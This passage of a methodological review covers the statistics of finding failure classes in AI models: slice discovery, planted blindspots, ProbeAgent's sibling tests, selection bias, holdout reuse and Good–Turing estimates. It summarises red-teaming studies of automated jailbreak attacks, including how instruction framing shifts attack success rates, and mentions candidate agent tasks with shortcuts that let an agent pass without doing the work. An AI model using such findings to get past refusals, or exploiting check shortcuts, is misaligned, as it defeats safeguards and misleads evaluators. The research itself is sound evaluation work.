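They also used some prompts to predict the worst risks among other prompts, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt had close variants among those used for the prediction. Qiu warns against this kind of split. Predicting the risk posed by entirely new requests would be a harder test.

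Methods for still rarer failures are at an early stage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if an event requires passing six thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten. They tested the method on models with one to four layers, and the rare event was the model producing a particular word or word fragment. Some rival methods often estimated zero, and another tended to overestimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that samples from the unmodified model and puts more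 effort into promising partial answers.

All these methods need someone to specify the failure and the population first. If nobody has thought of a class, a tester can't sample from it or steer a model towards it, and a random sample with no failures only puts an upper bound on how common it is. For a failure that affects one query in a million, that bound will usually be far too high to be useful, and an imaginative red teamer is more likely to find the failure than a random sample is.

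## Do discovered classes match real weaknesses?

Red teamers can find a few apparent classes in almost any set of failures, but some will be coincidences or topics that the testers happened to favour. A class matches a real weakness if the model fails more often on untried members of the class than on comparable inputs outside it. People who hold the causal view would also require the failures to have the same cause.

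### Planted weaknesses

One way to test a discovery method is to plant a weakness in a model and see whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino this way, but they couldn't tell whether a group that matched no planted weakness was a false alarm or a real weakness that nobody had planted.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial images. Their program, SpotCheck, draws pictures of simple shapes and trains a model to detect squares. To plant a "blindspot", it gives the wrong label to every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle together. The researchers confirmed that the trained models were right about 99% of the time outside the blindspots and almost never inside them. Because they knew every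 weakness, they could count false discoveries as well as missed blindspots.

They compared four methods, including Domino, Spotlight and their own PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's hidden layer to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and looks for clusters. A group of pictures returned by a method counted as part of a blindspot if at least 80% of the pictures came from that blindspot. The method counted as having found the blindspot if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. They then planted blindspots in models trained on real photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

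| Method | Blindspots found, artificial images | False groups, artificial images | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The low false-group rates are only limited evidence that the methods avoid false groups, because these models made hardly any errors outside the blindspots, so almost any group of errors would fall within a blindspot. The rates also leave out models on which a method found nothing. The researchers could not measure false groups on photographs, where they are more likely, because those models had natural weaknesses in addition to the blindspots.

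All four methods did worse when a model had more blindspots, and many of their misses came from merging two blindspots into one group. Most also did worse on narrower blindspots. Results depended heavily on the methods' settings, which a user can't tune without already knowing the model's weaknesses.

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones. Natural ones are probably weaker. The planted blindspots made the artificial-image models fail almost every time, while a red team may be looking for a class of inputs on which a model fails 5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

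Even a known weakness may contain several classes of failure. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a slice discovery method, again tested against known slices, and notes that a slice such as men with blond hair can contain smaller groups with separate problems. A method that splits the slice may have found a real distinction, but it would score lower on a test that rewards keeping the slice together.

### Known weaknesses of language models

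Stringham and colleagues used weaknesses that language models already had. They took exam questions labelled by subject and school mathematics problems labelled by skill, and counted a label as a known weakness if the model's error ratio on it was at least 0.5. They then tested whether four methods could rediscover these weaknesses from the questions.

The language model o3-mini rated how well the descriptions matched each known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings were close to a person's. The table summarises the scores over seven combinations of model and question set (six for mapper graphs).

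| Method | How it works | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o reads the questions the model got wrong and describes what they share | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
| D5 | GPT-4o compares the wrong answers with the right ones | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters embeddings, then refines each description with similar questions from outside the cluster | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |
| Mapper graphs | Links overlapping clusters of embeddings and merges those with many errors | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |

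The researchers read the descriptions themselves and found that those scored 4 usually had enough detail to be useful, while those scored 3 often lacked something important. Most of the results fall below 4.

Surprisingly, the direct method did best, even though it is never given a question that the model got right. This may be because the score for each known weakness uses only the best-matching description, so wrong descriptions don't lower it. A method that listed every subject in the benchmark would get a perfect score without discovering anything. One of the direct method's best scores, 4.5, was on mathematics questions for which all five subjects counted as known weaknesses, so the method could do well by naming the subjects of the questions it was given. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to compare everything the methods produce.

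They also tested whether descriptions help people predict errors. An earlier study had taught people about a model's failure patterns and found that they answered exam questions no more accurately with the model's help. But someone can know that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. In the new study, 20 people, mostly NLP doctoral students and their friends, decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then read the earlier study's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

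Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone saw the same questions twice and no group repeated them without the teaching. More worryingly, accuracy at anticipating the model's errors fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't clearly fit. A description can therefore help on average and still make people much worse at predicting particular errors.

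### How people read a group of failures

Interpreting errors by hand has similar problems. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that analysed the errors of language-processing models. Each paper examined between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The categories in such papers can also be vague. Ten people who had built reading-comprehension models tried to reproduce a published category called "imprecise answer boundaries", for answers that contain slightly too much or too little text. They were very confident that they had succeeded, but their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One person allowed the answer to be off by up to two words on each side, while another required a high overlap with the correct words.

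Errudite is a tool that makes people write such definitions as exact queries, which it runs over successes as well as failures. One example involves BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. Four of the ten participants suspected that when the answer is a number, other numbers in the passage ("distractors") often mislead the model. A broader query, which also covered people, dates, places and other entities, found 192 errors of this kind, or 5.7% of the total. Anyone who read those cases would probably have been convinced that distractors were misleading the model.

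But BiDAF answered 80% of the questions about entities exactly right, and 79% when the passage also contained a possible distractor. So passages with distractors are not a failure class in the slice discovery sense. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF switched to the right answer 48% of the time, chose a different wrong answer 29% of the time, and otherwise picked the same stretch of text, which now contained the symbol.

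Distractors seem to contribute to many of the 192 errors, though removing the answer a model chose would make almost any question easier. But a feature can explain some individual failures without making failure noticeably more common among all the inputs that have it. A developer therefore needs the comparison between 80% and 79% to find out where the model is weak, even if the replacement test is the one needed for repairing the 192 errors.

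### Do people's hypotheses hold on other images?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs, without planting any weaknesses in it. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, with up to 20 images per slice, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The 60 slices came in equal numbers from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that drew images at random from the model's errors.

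To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers used CLIP to find matching photographs and confirmed the matches by hand. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
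|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the baseline. The baseline's 35% shows how often people's hypotheses are correct even when the group they see is meaningless. Students can probably guess that a model will miss broccoli covered in cheese, whichever errors they see. So a correct hypothesis alone is weak evidence that a discovery method has found a real group.

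Coherence didn't help identify correct hypotheses. When a hypothesis fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from those two methods. This undermines coherence tests like the one for ProbeLLM, in which Huang and colleagues asked people to spot the failure that came from a different cluster. Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a coherent group can mislead. If a model is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. The user would then see a coherent group of zebras with people on which the model always fails.

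People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

The share of correct hypotheses is approximate. The researchers searched for matching photographs in the same collection that the slices came from, so some of the original errors may have been among them. The results also varied with the search method. In a comparison using five hypotheses, the model was right on 47% of the matching photographs found by one way of using CLIP and 30% of those found by another. Johnson and colleagues report that their main findings held under both methods, but whether a single hypothesis counts as correct could easily depend on which one is used, much as the failure rates of MULTIMON's descriptions depended on who wrote the examples.

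### How many explanations language models consider

In many newer methods, a language model writes the group's description. The model may be more consistent than three students, but this is a drawback if it repeatedly produces the same explanation and leaves out others that fit equally well.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on puzzles whose correct solutions are all known. In one kind of puzzle, a model sees what happens when someone disturbs each part of a small system, and proposes diagrams of which parts affect which. The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were solutions, then recorded validity (the share of proposals that fitted the observations) and recovery (the share of all solutions the model found).

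When there were few solutions, the best models found nearly all of them. When there were 160, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but the models recovered only 71%, 72% and 58% of the solutions because they repeated themselves. Drawing 160 times at random with replacement from a list of all 160 would recover about 63%. On the hardest logic puzzles, recovery ranged from 11% to 48% across seven models. The models preferred simple solutions, and in one comparison none of them found any of the more complex ones. Asking for three times as many proposals changed recovery by between −10 and +2 percentage points in the three models tested.

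These puzzles don't involve model failures, and newer models may do better. GPT-5 and Grok 4 already found every solution to a small problem built from real yeast genetics. The results are still a good reason not to treat a language model's description as the only candidate. In the Portuguese recipe example, a model might generate "recipes", "Portuguese" and "tables" in various wordings but never mention the arithmetic. Each description would fit all the failures, so checking the descriptions against those failures would not reveal that the arithmetic was missing.

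### ProbeAgent's tests on new tasks

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which extends ProbeLLM to agents, is the most ambitious recent attempt to test explanations. An agent here is a language model plus a "harness", the software that manages the model's context and controls when the model stops. An agent may fail to produce a required report because the calculation was too hard, or because it finished the calculation but stopped without saving the file, and these problems need different fixes.

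ProbeAgent starts from benchmark tasks that an agent has failed. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, builds new versions of them, each with a working environment, instructions, a program that checks the result and a reference solution. A task is accepted only if the reference solution passes the check and doing nothing fails it. A separate session of the same model then reviews the task for mistakes.

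In 1,451 rounds of building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Even so, six of 20 accepted environments checked by hand had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Some apparent agent failures may therefore be faults in the task, although a separate classification of 940 failures attributed only about 5% to the harness or formatting.

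When an agent fails an accepted task, GPT-5.6-sol reads the record of the run and proposes an explanation that names the mistake, the stage at which it happened, what triggered it and an action that would have corrected it. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change other things, such as the subject, data or tools. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake.

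This is a much harder test than asking whether an explanation sounds right. The search produced 239 explanations and had time to test 119 of them:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings were tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings described an error that never recurred. A capable model wrote these plausible explanations with the full record of the run, so the result is a strong reason not to build a failure class from a single transcript.

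### What the verdict rule can show

Huang and colleagues label an error "agent behavior" if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, "task-specific" if it recurs in none, and "weak" otherwise. An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any of that sibling's runs, so the two-thirds standard is easier to meet than it sounds.

The search used three runs per task. If an error occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that a sibling counts is

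q = 1 − (1 − p)³

With three siblings, at least two must count, which has probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³

An error that occurs in 30% of runs gives q = 0.657 and meets the criterion about 73% of the time. The table shows the chance of each verdict for other rates.

| Error rate per run | "Agent behavior" | "Weak" | "Task-specific" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
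| 20% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| 30% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

A low bar would be acceptable if Huang and colleagues compared the siblings with similar tasks that lacked the trigger, but every sibling they describe keeps it. So the test can show that an agent repeats an error in several settings, but not that the trigger contributes to the error.

One published description, based on four failures by Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, is that when the agent has to deliver a JSON file, it keeps researching until the run ends and never creates the file. Suppose an agent fails this way on 30% of research tasks, whatever the output format. Siblings that require JSON would still confirm the explanation 73% of the time. A developer might then work on how the agent handles JSON, when the real problem is that it doesn't stop researching in time. Siblings that require a spreadsheet or a plain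 answer would reveal the mistake.

High general error rates are realistic. In one harness, Claude Sonnet 5 timed out on 46% of runs. An error that accompanied every timeout would meet the criterion 93% of the time, whatever trigger was proposed.

The 20 successes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If all 94 errors had occurred in 10% of runs regardless of the trigger, about 17 would have met the criterion. The real results had more errors at both extremes than a uniform 10% rate would predict, so some errors are more persistent than others. But we can't tell from the count of 20 how many triggers are real.

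Mistakes by the judge could add to the problem, because one false alarm in three runs is enough for a sibling to count. If the judge wrongly saw the error in 10% of runs, an error that never recurred would still have an 18% chance of getting the "agent behavior" verdict.

The rule can also reject real weaknesses. An error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of appearing in none of the nine, and would then count as "task-specific". Some of the 48 explanations may have been wrongly rejected this way. Running the original task more often would help, because if the error is rare there too, its absence from the siblings is only weak evidence that it is task-specific.

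Adding siblings without the trigger would fix the main problem, but it would take more runs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 30% with the trigger from 10% without it, a tester needs about 60 runs of each kind, and more if runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Nine of each would be enough to detect only a very large difference.

### Are ProbeAgent's groups real?

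ProbeAgent also groups failures from different tasks. It computes an embedding of each explanation, links pairs that seem to describe the same error, and splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to one another than to failures outside it. This produced 505 groups from 961 failures. Without the splitting step, there were only 23 groups, and one contained 650 failures because chains of small similarities joined very different errors.

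To compare the two versions, Huang and colleagues held back a quarter of the failures and had GPT-5.6-sol match them to the descriptions. The same model then judged whether each matched failure had the same error as the first member of its group. It agreed with 91.8% of the matches when the groups had been split and 78.0% when they had not. This is decent evidence that the large group was a mixture, but it doesn't show that 505 is the right number of groups, since other settings produced different numbers with similar agreement. Using the language model to help decide which pairs to link made no clear difference, since a simple similarity threshold reached 92.1% agreement.

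Most of the groups also contain only one failure (361 of 565, in the full set of 1,244 failures), so calling every group a "failure mode" is generous. Only 33 groups are linked to an explanation that met the sibling criterion, and 404 are not linked to any sibling test.

The human evaluation was careful but small. Two annotators looked at 30 failures, each with its assigned description and a similar one from another group, and were not told which was which. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the alternatives. This is a better test than the odd-one-out test for ProbeLLM, because the annotators had to compare the description with what the agent did. The results show that the descriptions of individual failures are mostly accurate, but the annotators did not check whether the errors recur or whether the triggers matter.

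If the groups reflect real weaknesses, agents that share a model or a harness should have more groups in common than unrelated agents do. Four of nine related pairs (44%) shared at least one group, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs (14%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the nine pairs reuse the same few agents, so they are not independent. Timeouts also account for some of the overlap. Counting only completed runs for the pairs with different harnesses leaves three related pairs that share a group. The related pairs also started from the same four benchmark tasks, so if the other pairs' tasks were less alike, task similarity could explain part of the gap.

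### A test that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would combine the best parts of these studies. Researchers would take descriptions from a discovery method and descriptions the same person or model wrote from randomly chosen failures, as in Johnson and colleagues' baseline. Someone who didn't know which were which would write pairs of new inputs for each description, one with the suspected feature and one as similar as possible without it. The target model would attempt every input many times, and the judge would not know which inputs had the feature.

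The discovered classes would match real weaknesses if, for most of them, the model failed clearly more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, and if this gap was larger than for descriptions based on random failures. Tong and colleagues came fairly close to testing this when they compared MULTIMON's descriptions with ones based on random sentences, but they did not test matched pairs with and without each feature.

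If the model failed equally often with and without the feature, it might still have a weakness, but the description would be wrong about which inputs belong to the class. If descriptions written from random failures did just as well, the discovery method would add nothing to what the writer could already guess. To show that the failures also share a cause, the researchers would have to remove the proposed cause, as Murray and colleagues did by retraining Tülu, and find that failures became rarer inside the class but stayed as common on similar inputs outside it.

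## What does searching for failures do to the evidence?

New inputs matter in these tests because the inputs that first made someone notice a class are biased evidence about it. People notice a group of prompts when its failure count is high, which can happen because the model is weak on those prompts or because of luck.

Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 prompts into 40 unrelated slices of 25, and the model's true failure rate is 10% in every slice, so there is nothing to find. The average slice will have 2.5 failures, and any one slice has only a 3.3% chance of having six or more. But the chance that at least one of the 40 does is

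1 − (1 − 0.033)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.74

On average, the worst slice has about 6.2 failures, which looks like a failure rate of 25%. If the tester then runs 25 fresh prompts from that slice, the expected number of failures is 2.5 again. The model hasn't changed, but the first count was higher because the tester picked the slice with the most failures.

Real weaknesses also look smaller on fresh data. Suppose four of the 40 slices have a true failure rate of 20%, and the tester flags every slice with at least six failures.

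| Slices | Chance of a flag | Expected number flagged | Average rate when flagged | Average rate on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with a true rate of 20% | 38% | 1.5 | 28% | 20% |
| 36 with a true rate of 10% | 3.3% | 1.2 | 25% | 10% |
| All 40 | | 2.7 | 27% | 16% |

Nearly half of the flagged slices are ordinary. The rest really are weak, but they look worse than they are because the tester reports a slice only when it happens to fail unusually often in testing.

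In this example, we know that the tester looked at 40 slices. But a person or language model that reads a log and reports a problem with Portuguese tables has also passed over many other patterns without counting them, so the bias is still there and nobody can calculate its size.

### Testing a group on the data that defined it

Clustering has a related problem. The algorithm groups similar points, so its clusters will differ on the measurements it used even if the data contain no real groups.

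Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrate this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell. They clustered the cells by gene activity into three groups and ran a standard test for differences between the group averages. For every pair of groups, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Their corrected test calculates that chance using only datasets that would have produced the same clusters. It gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, and so no evidence of real groups.

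Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. If an analyst clusters half of the cells, assigns the other half to the nearest clusters and compares the same measurements, the new groups will differ because those measurements determined which cells went into each group.

Failure classes often avoid this difficulty because the judge's verdict is separate from the text of the prompt. If a tester clusters prompts by wording alone, assigns fresh prompts to the clusters and only then runs the model, an ordinary comparison of failure rates is valid. The difficulty arises when the outcome helps to form the groups, as in Kour and colleagues' score-matched merging. Fresh prompts fix this only if the tester can assign them to groups before seeing the model's answers. A tester can't do this with ProbeLLM's clusters until someone turns each cluster into a description of inputs, because half of each embedded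 text describes an error the model has already made.

The corrected test can also miss real groups. In data on 107 penguins, it rightly found no significant difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, compared with 0.004 for the standard test). But it found no significant difference for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly separate on a plot. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means. Biologists may need such tests because new cells are expensive, but a red team can usually get new prompts cheaply.

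### A confirmation set with matched controls

The simplest remedy is to keep the data in which someone first noticed the class (the discovery set) separate from a confirmation set of fresh inputs. The tester decides on the class description, the judge and the sample size before collecting the confirmation set, and doesn't change them afterward.

Suppose the slice with six failures in 25 consists of requests for letters of complaint. The tester collects 200 fresh requests of this kind and 200 matched controls, such as requests for letters of thanks to the same companies about the same products. That is enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 10% to 20%. Here are two possible results:

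| | Complaints | Controls | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice was bad luck | 22 of 200 = 11% | 19 of 200 = 9.5% | 1.5 points (−4.4 to 7.4) |
| The slice was a real weakness | 41 of 200 = 20.5% | 19 of 200 = 9.5% | 11 points (4.1 to 17.9) |

The first result rules out a gap close to the 14 points seen in the discovery set, but it does not rule out a small one. The second confirms the class but suggests it is less severe than it first looked. In either case, the tester should report only the confirmation figures, because adding the original 25 prompts would bring back some of the bias.

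The controls matter because other things may have changed since discovery. The developer may have updated the model, or the new prompts may be harder.

This takes 400 more prompts for one candidate class, when the discovery set had only 1,000. The tester could instead set aside half of the original prompts for confirmation, but that would leave only 12 or 13 per slice for discovery, making a real weakness easier to miss.

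### Correcting for many tests

When there is no fresh data, for example because the only evidence is a log of past incidents, the tester can demand stronger evidence from the discovery set. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the 40 slices becomes 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.00125. If the baseline rate is known to be 10%, a slice needs nine failures in 25 to meet that threshold, instead of six.

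A slice with a true failure rate of 40% still reaches nine failures 73% of the time, but one with a true rate of 20% does so only 5% of the time. The correction therefore removes nearly all the moderate weaknesses along with the false alarms.

Slice Finder, the tool from Chung and colleagues, uses a more flexible rule called alpha-investing. In the standard version, the program starts with a budget, such as 0.05, and chooses a significance level *a* for each test. The budget falls by *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) after a test that finds nothing and rises by a fixed amount, such as 0.05, after a discovery. With tests at the 0.01 level, four in a row that find nothing would use up about 0.04, and one discovery would more than restore it.

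Alpha-investing suits an open-ended search because nobody has to know the number of tests in advance. However, the results depend on the order of the tests, and a run of unproductive slices can exhaust the budget before the program reaches a real weakness. The guarantee is also weaker than Bonferroni's, which limits the chance of reporting any false slice. Alpha-investing limits, roughly, the share of reported slices that are false.

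*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers both kinds of guarantee for large collections of overlapping groups. To get bounds that hold for every group at once, its program resamples the data many times and records the largest deviation in any group each time, after adjusting for group size. The margin of error is set so that only 5% of these largest deviations exceed it. An auditor can then look at all the results and pick the worst group, because the margin already allows for that choice.

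A simplified version for the 40 equal slices shows how large the margin has to be. The worst slice has eight or fewer failures about 98% of the time and seven or fewer about 91%, so a 95% margin has to allow for eight. Eight is 5.5 more than expected, which makes the margin 22 percentage points. A slice with an observed rate of 24% could therefore have a true rate as low as 2%.

The guarantees are more useful with more data. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate seemed to be at least 5 points above average, using a method that limits the expected share of false flags to 10%. They think this looser guarantee is reasonable for flags because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that the program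 treats it fairly. A red team that only wants a list of things to investigate could make the same choice.

Their guarantees hold in large samples, and the bounds are loose for small groups. The guarantees also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which adaptive search violates.

### Reusing a confirmation set

If a confirmation set doesn't support a proposed class of failure, the tester may narrow the class's description to fit the cases that did fail. The set has then been used for discovery, so it is no longer fresh evidence for the narrower class.

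*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how serious this can be with a simulation on random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 features, and the labels were unrelated to the features. A simulated analyst selected 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The holdout set was no longer independent evidence, because the analyst had used it to choose the features.

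Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, the program compares the answers from the training data and the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

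This prevented the false result in the experiment. But the formal guarantee requires far too many prompts for a red team. The theorem would require a holdout set of about 25 million prompts to answer 40 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones.

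A simpler idea in the same paper is more practical for a small team. If the tester learns only "pass" or "fail" from each test, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible histories after five tests. If the design of a sixth test depends on those results, its false alarm rate can be at most 32 times its nominal level. Running it at 0.05 ÷ 32, or about 0.0016, keeps that rate at or below 5%. The tester can't look at the individual failures, which is difficult because they are what a red teamer most wants to see.

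### How instructions shape the search

The methods above correct for choosing among results, but not for the earlier choice of where to look. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison.

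This gave 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR, the automated attack method. Sending these to five target models produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored them all. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
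|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Most of these differences are modest, but they can be large for a single model. On physical harm, attacks against GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and 5.3% with the most specific ones, apparently because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. Two red teams could therefore test the same model for "physical harm" and reach different conclusions about how vulnerable it is.

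Other features of the instructions affected the success rate. It was 21.7% with examples and 14.4% without them. It was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate than short or long ones. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target.

The evidence about examples and definitions is weak because Feffer and colleagues did not vary them independently. Each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so any other difference between the texts could explain the results. Their statistical model also doesn't account for similarities among the 100 attacks written from the same set of instructions, so its p-values are probably too small.

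They estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery".

Attacks may succeed more often on psychological harm than on physical harm because the model really is weaker there. A difference in success rates between broad and specific instructions for the same kind of harm is better evidence that the wording affected the result.

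### Stopping when a failure appears

The decision to stop also affects the evidence. Suppose the model fails on 10% of prompts, and many testers each stop at their first failure and report one failure out of however many prompts they tried. Someone who fails on the first prompt reports 100%, and someone who needs five prompts reports 20%. The average of the reported rates is

0.1 ÷ 0.9 × ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.256

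or more than two and a half times the true rate. Dividing the total number of failures by the total number of prompts avoids most of this bias, provided that the testers recorded every attempt. A single tester can instead decide in advance to stop at the *k*th failure and estimate the rate as (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of prompts. If the fifth failure comes on the 50th prompt, the estimate is 4 ÷ 49, or 8.2%, rather than 10%.

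### Estimating what remains unfound

Red teamers also want to know how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed by using the number of species it found only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to software testing, treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma codes, is

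chance that the next observation is of a new class = classes seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If a red team has found 120 failures and 12 of them are the only failure in their class, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new class is about 12 ÷ 120, or 10%. The estimate comes from counting how many of the 120 would have belonged to a new class if found last. Only those 12 would have, because every other failure shares its class with at least one more.

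The 10% estimate is the chance that the next failure belongs to a new class. If the team needed 2,400 prompts to get its 120 failures, only 5% of prompts produced a failure, so the chance that the next prompt reveals a new class is about 0.5%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing classes or their severity, since the missing 10% could be one fairly common class or a hundred rare ones.

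With only 120 failures, the estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on its error for *N* independent observations, which holds with probability 1 − γ:

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

For 120 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to 47 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 57%. The bound covers the worst case, and the error will often be much smaller. But guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points would take more than 10,000 failures.

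The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind also depends on how finely someone groups the failures. Of ProbeAgent's 1,244 failures, 361 were alone in their groups, which would put that chance at 29%. Merging similar groups would lower the estimate without any new tests.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Böhme assumes that the chance of hitting each class stays roughly the same throughout the campaign, but red teamers deliberately change it. Suppose a team has found 60 failures, 12 of which are the only one in their class, so the estimate is 12/60, or 20%. The team then finds a reliable jailbreak and uses it to produce 60 more failures of a class it already knew. The estimate falls to 12/120, or 10%, although the team has learned nothing about the rest of the model. A search that rewards novelty could instead raise the estimate by producing many classes with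 one failure each.

Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, have the same problem when they build on inputs that reached new code. Böhme's early tests with such a fuzzer were fairly encouraging, and the bias shrank as campaigns grew longer, but there were exceptions. Ten minutes into one test, the method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark, but it reached 83.3%.

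Later work was more pessimistic. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed estimators that allow for the changing probabilities. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead reconstructs non-adaptive campaigns from the data of an adaptive one and extrapolates from those. But Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that feedback in modern fuzzers still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach.

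Good–Turing can also err in the other direction when one test reveals several classes at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 ÷ 100. A red team could do the same with long conversations. If its 12 once-seen classes came from only eight of 120 failed conversations, the estimate would be 6.7% instead of 10%.

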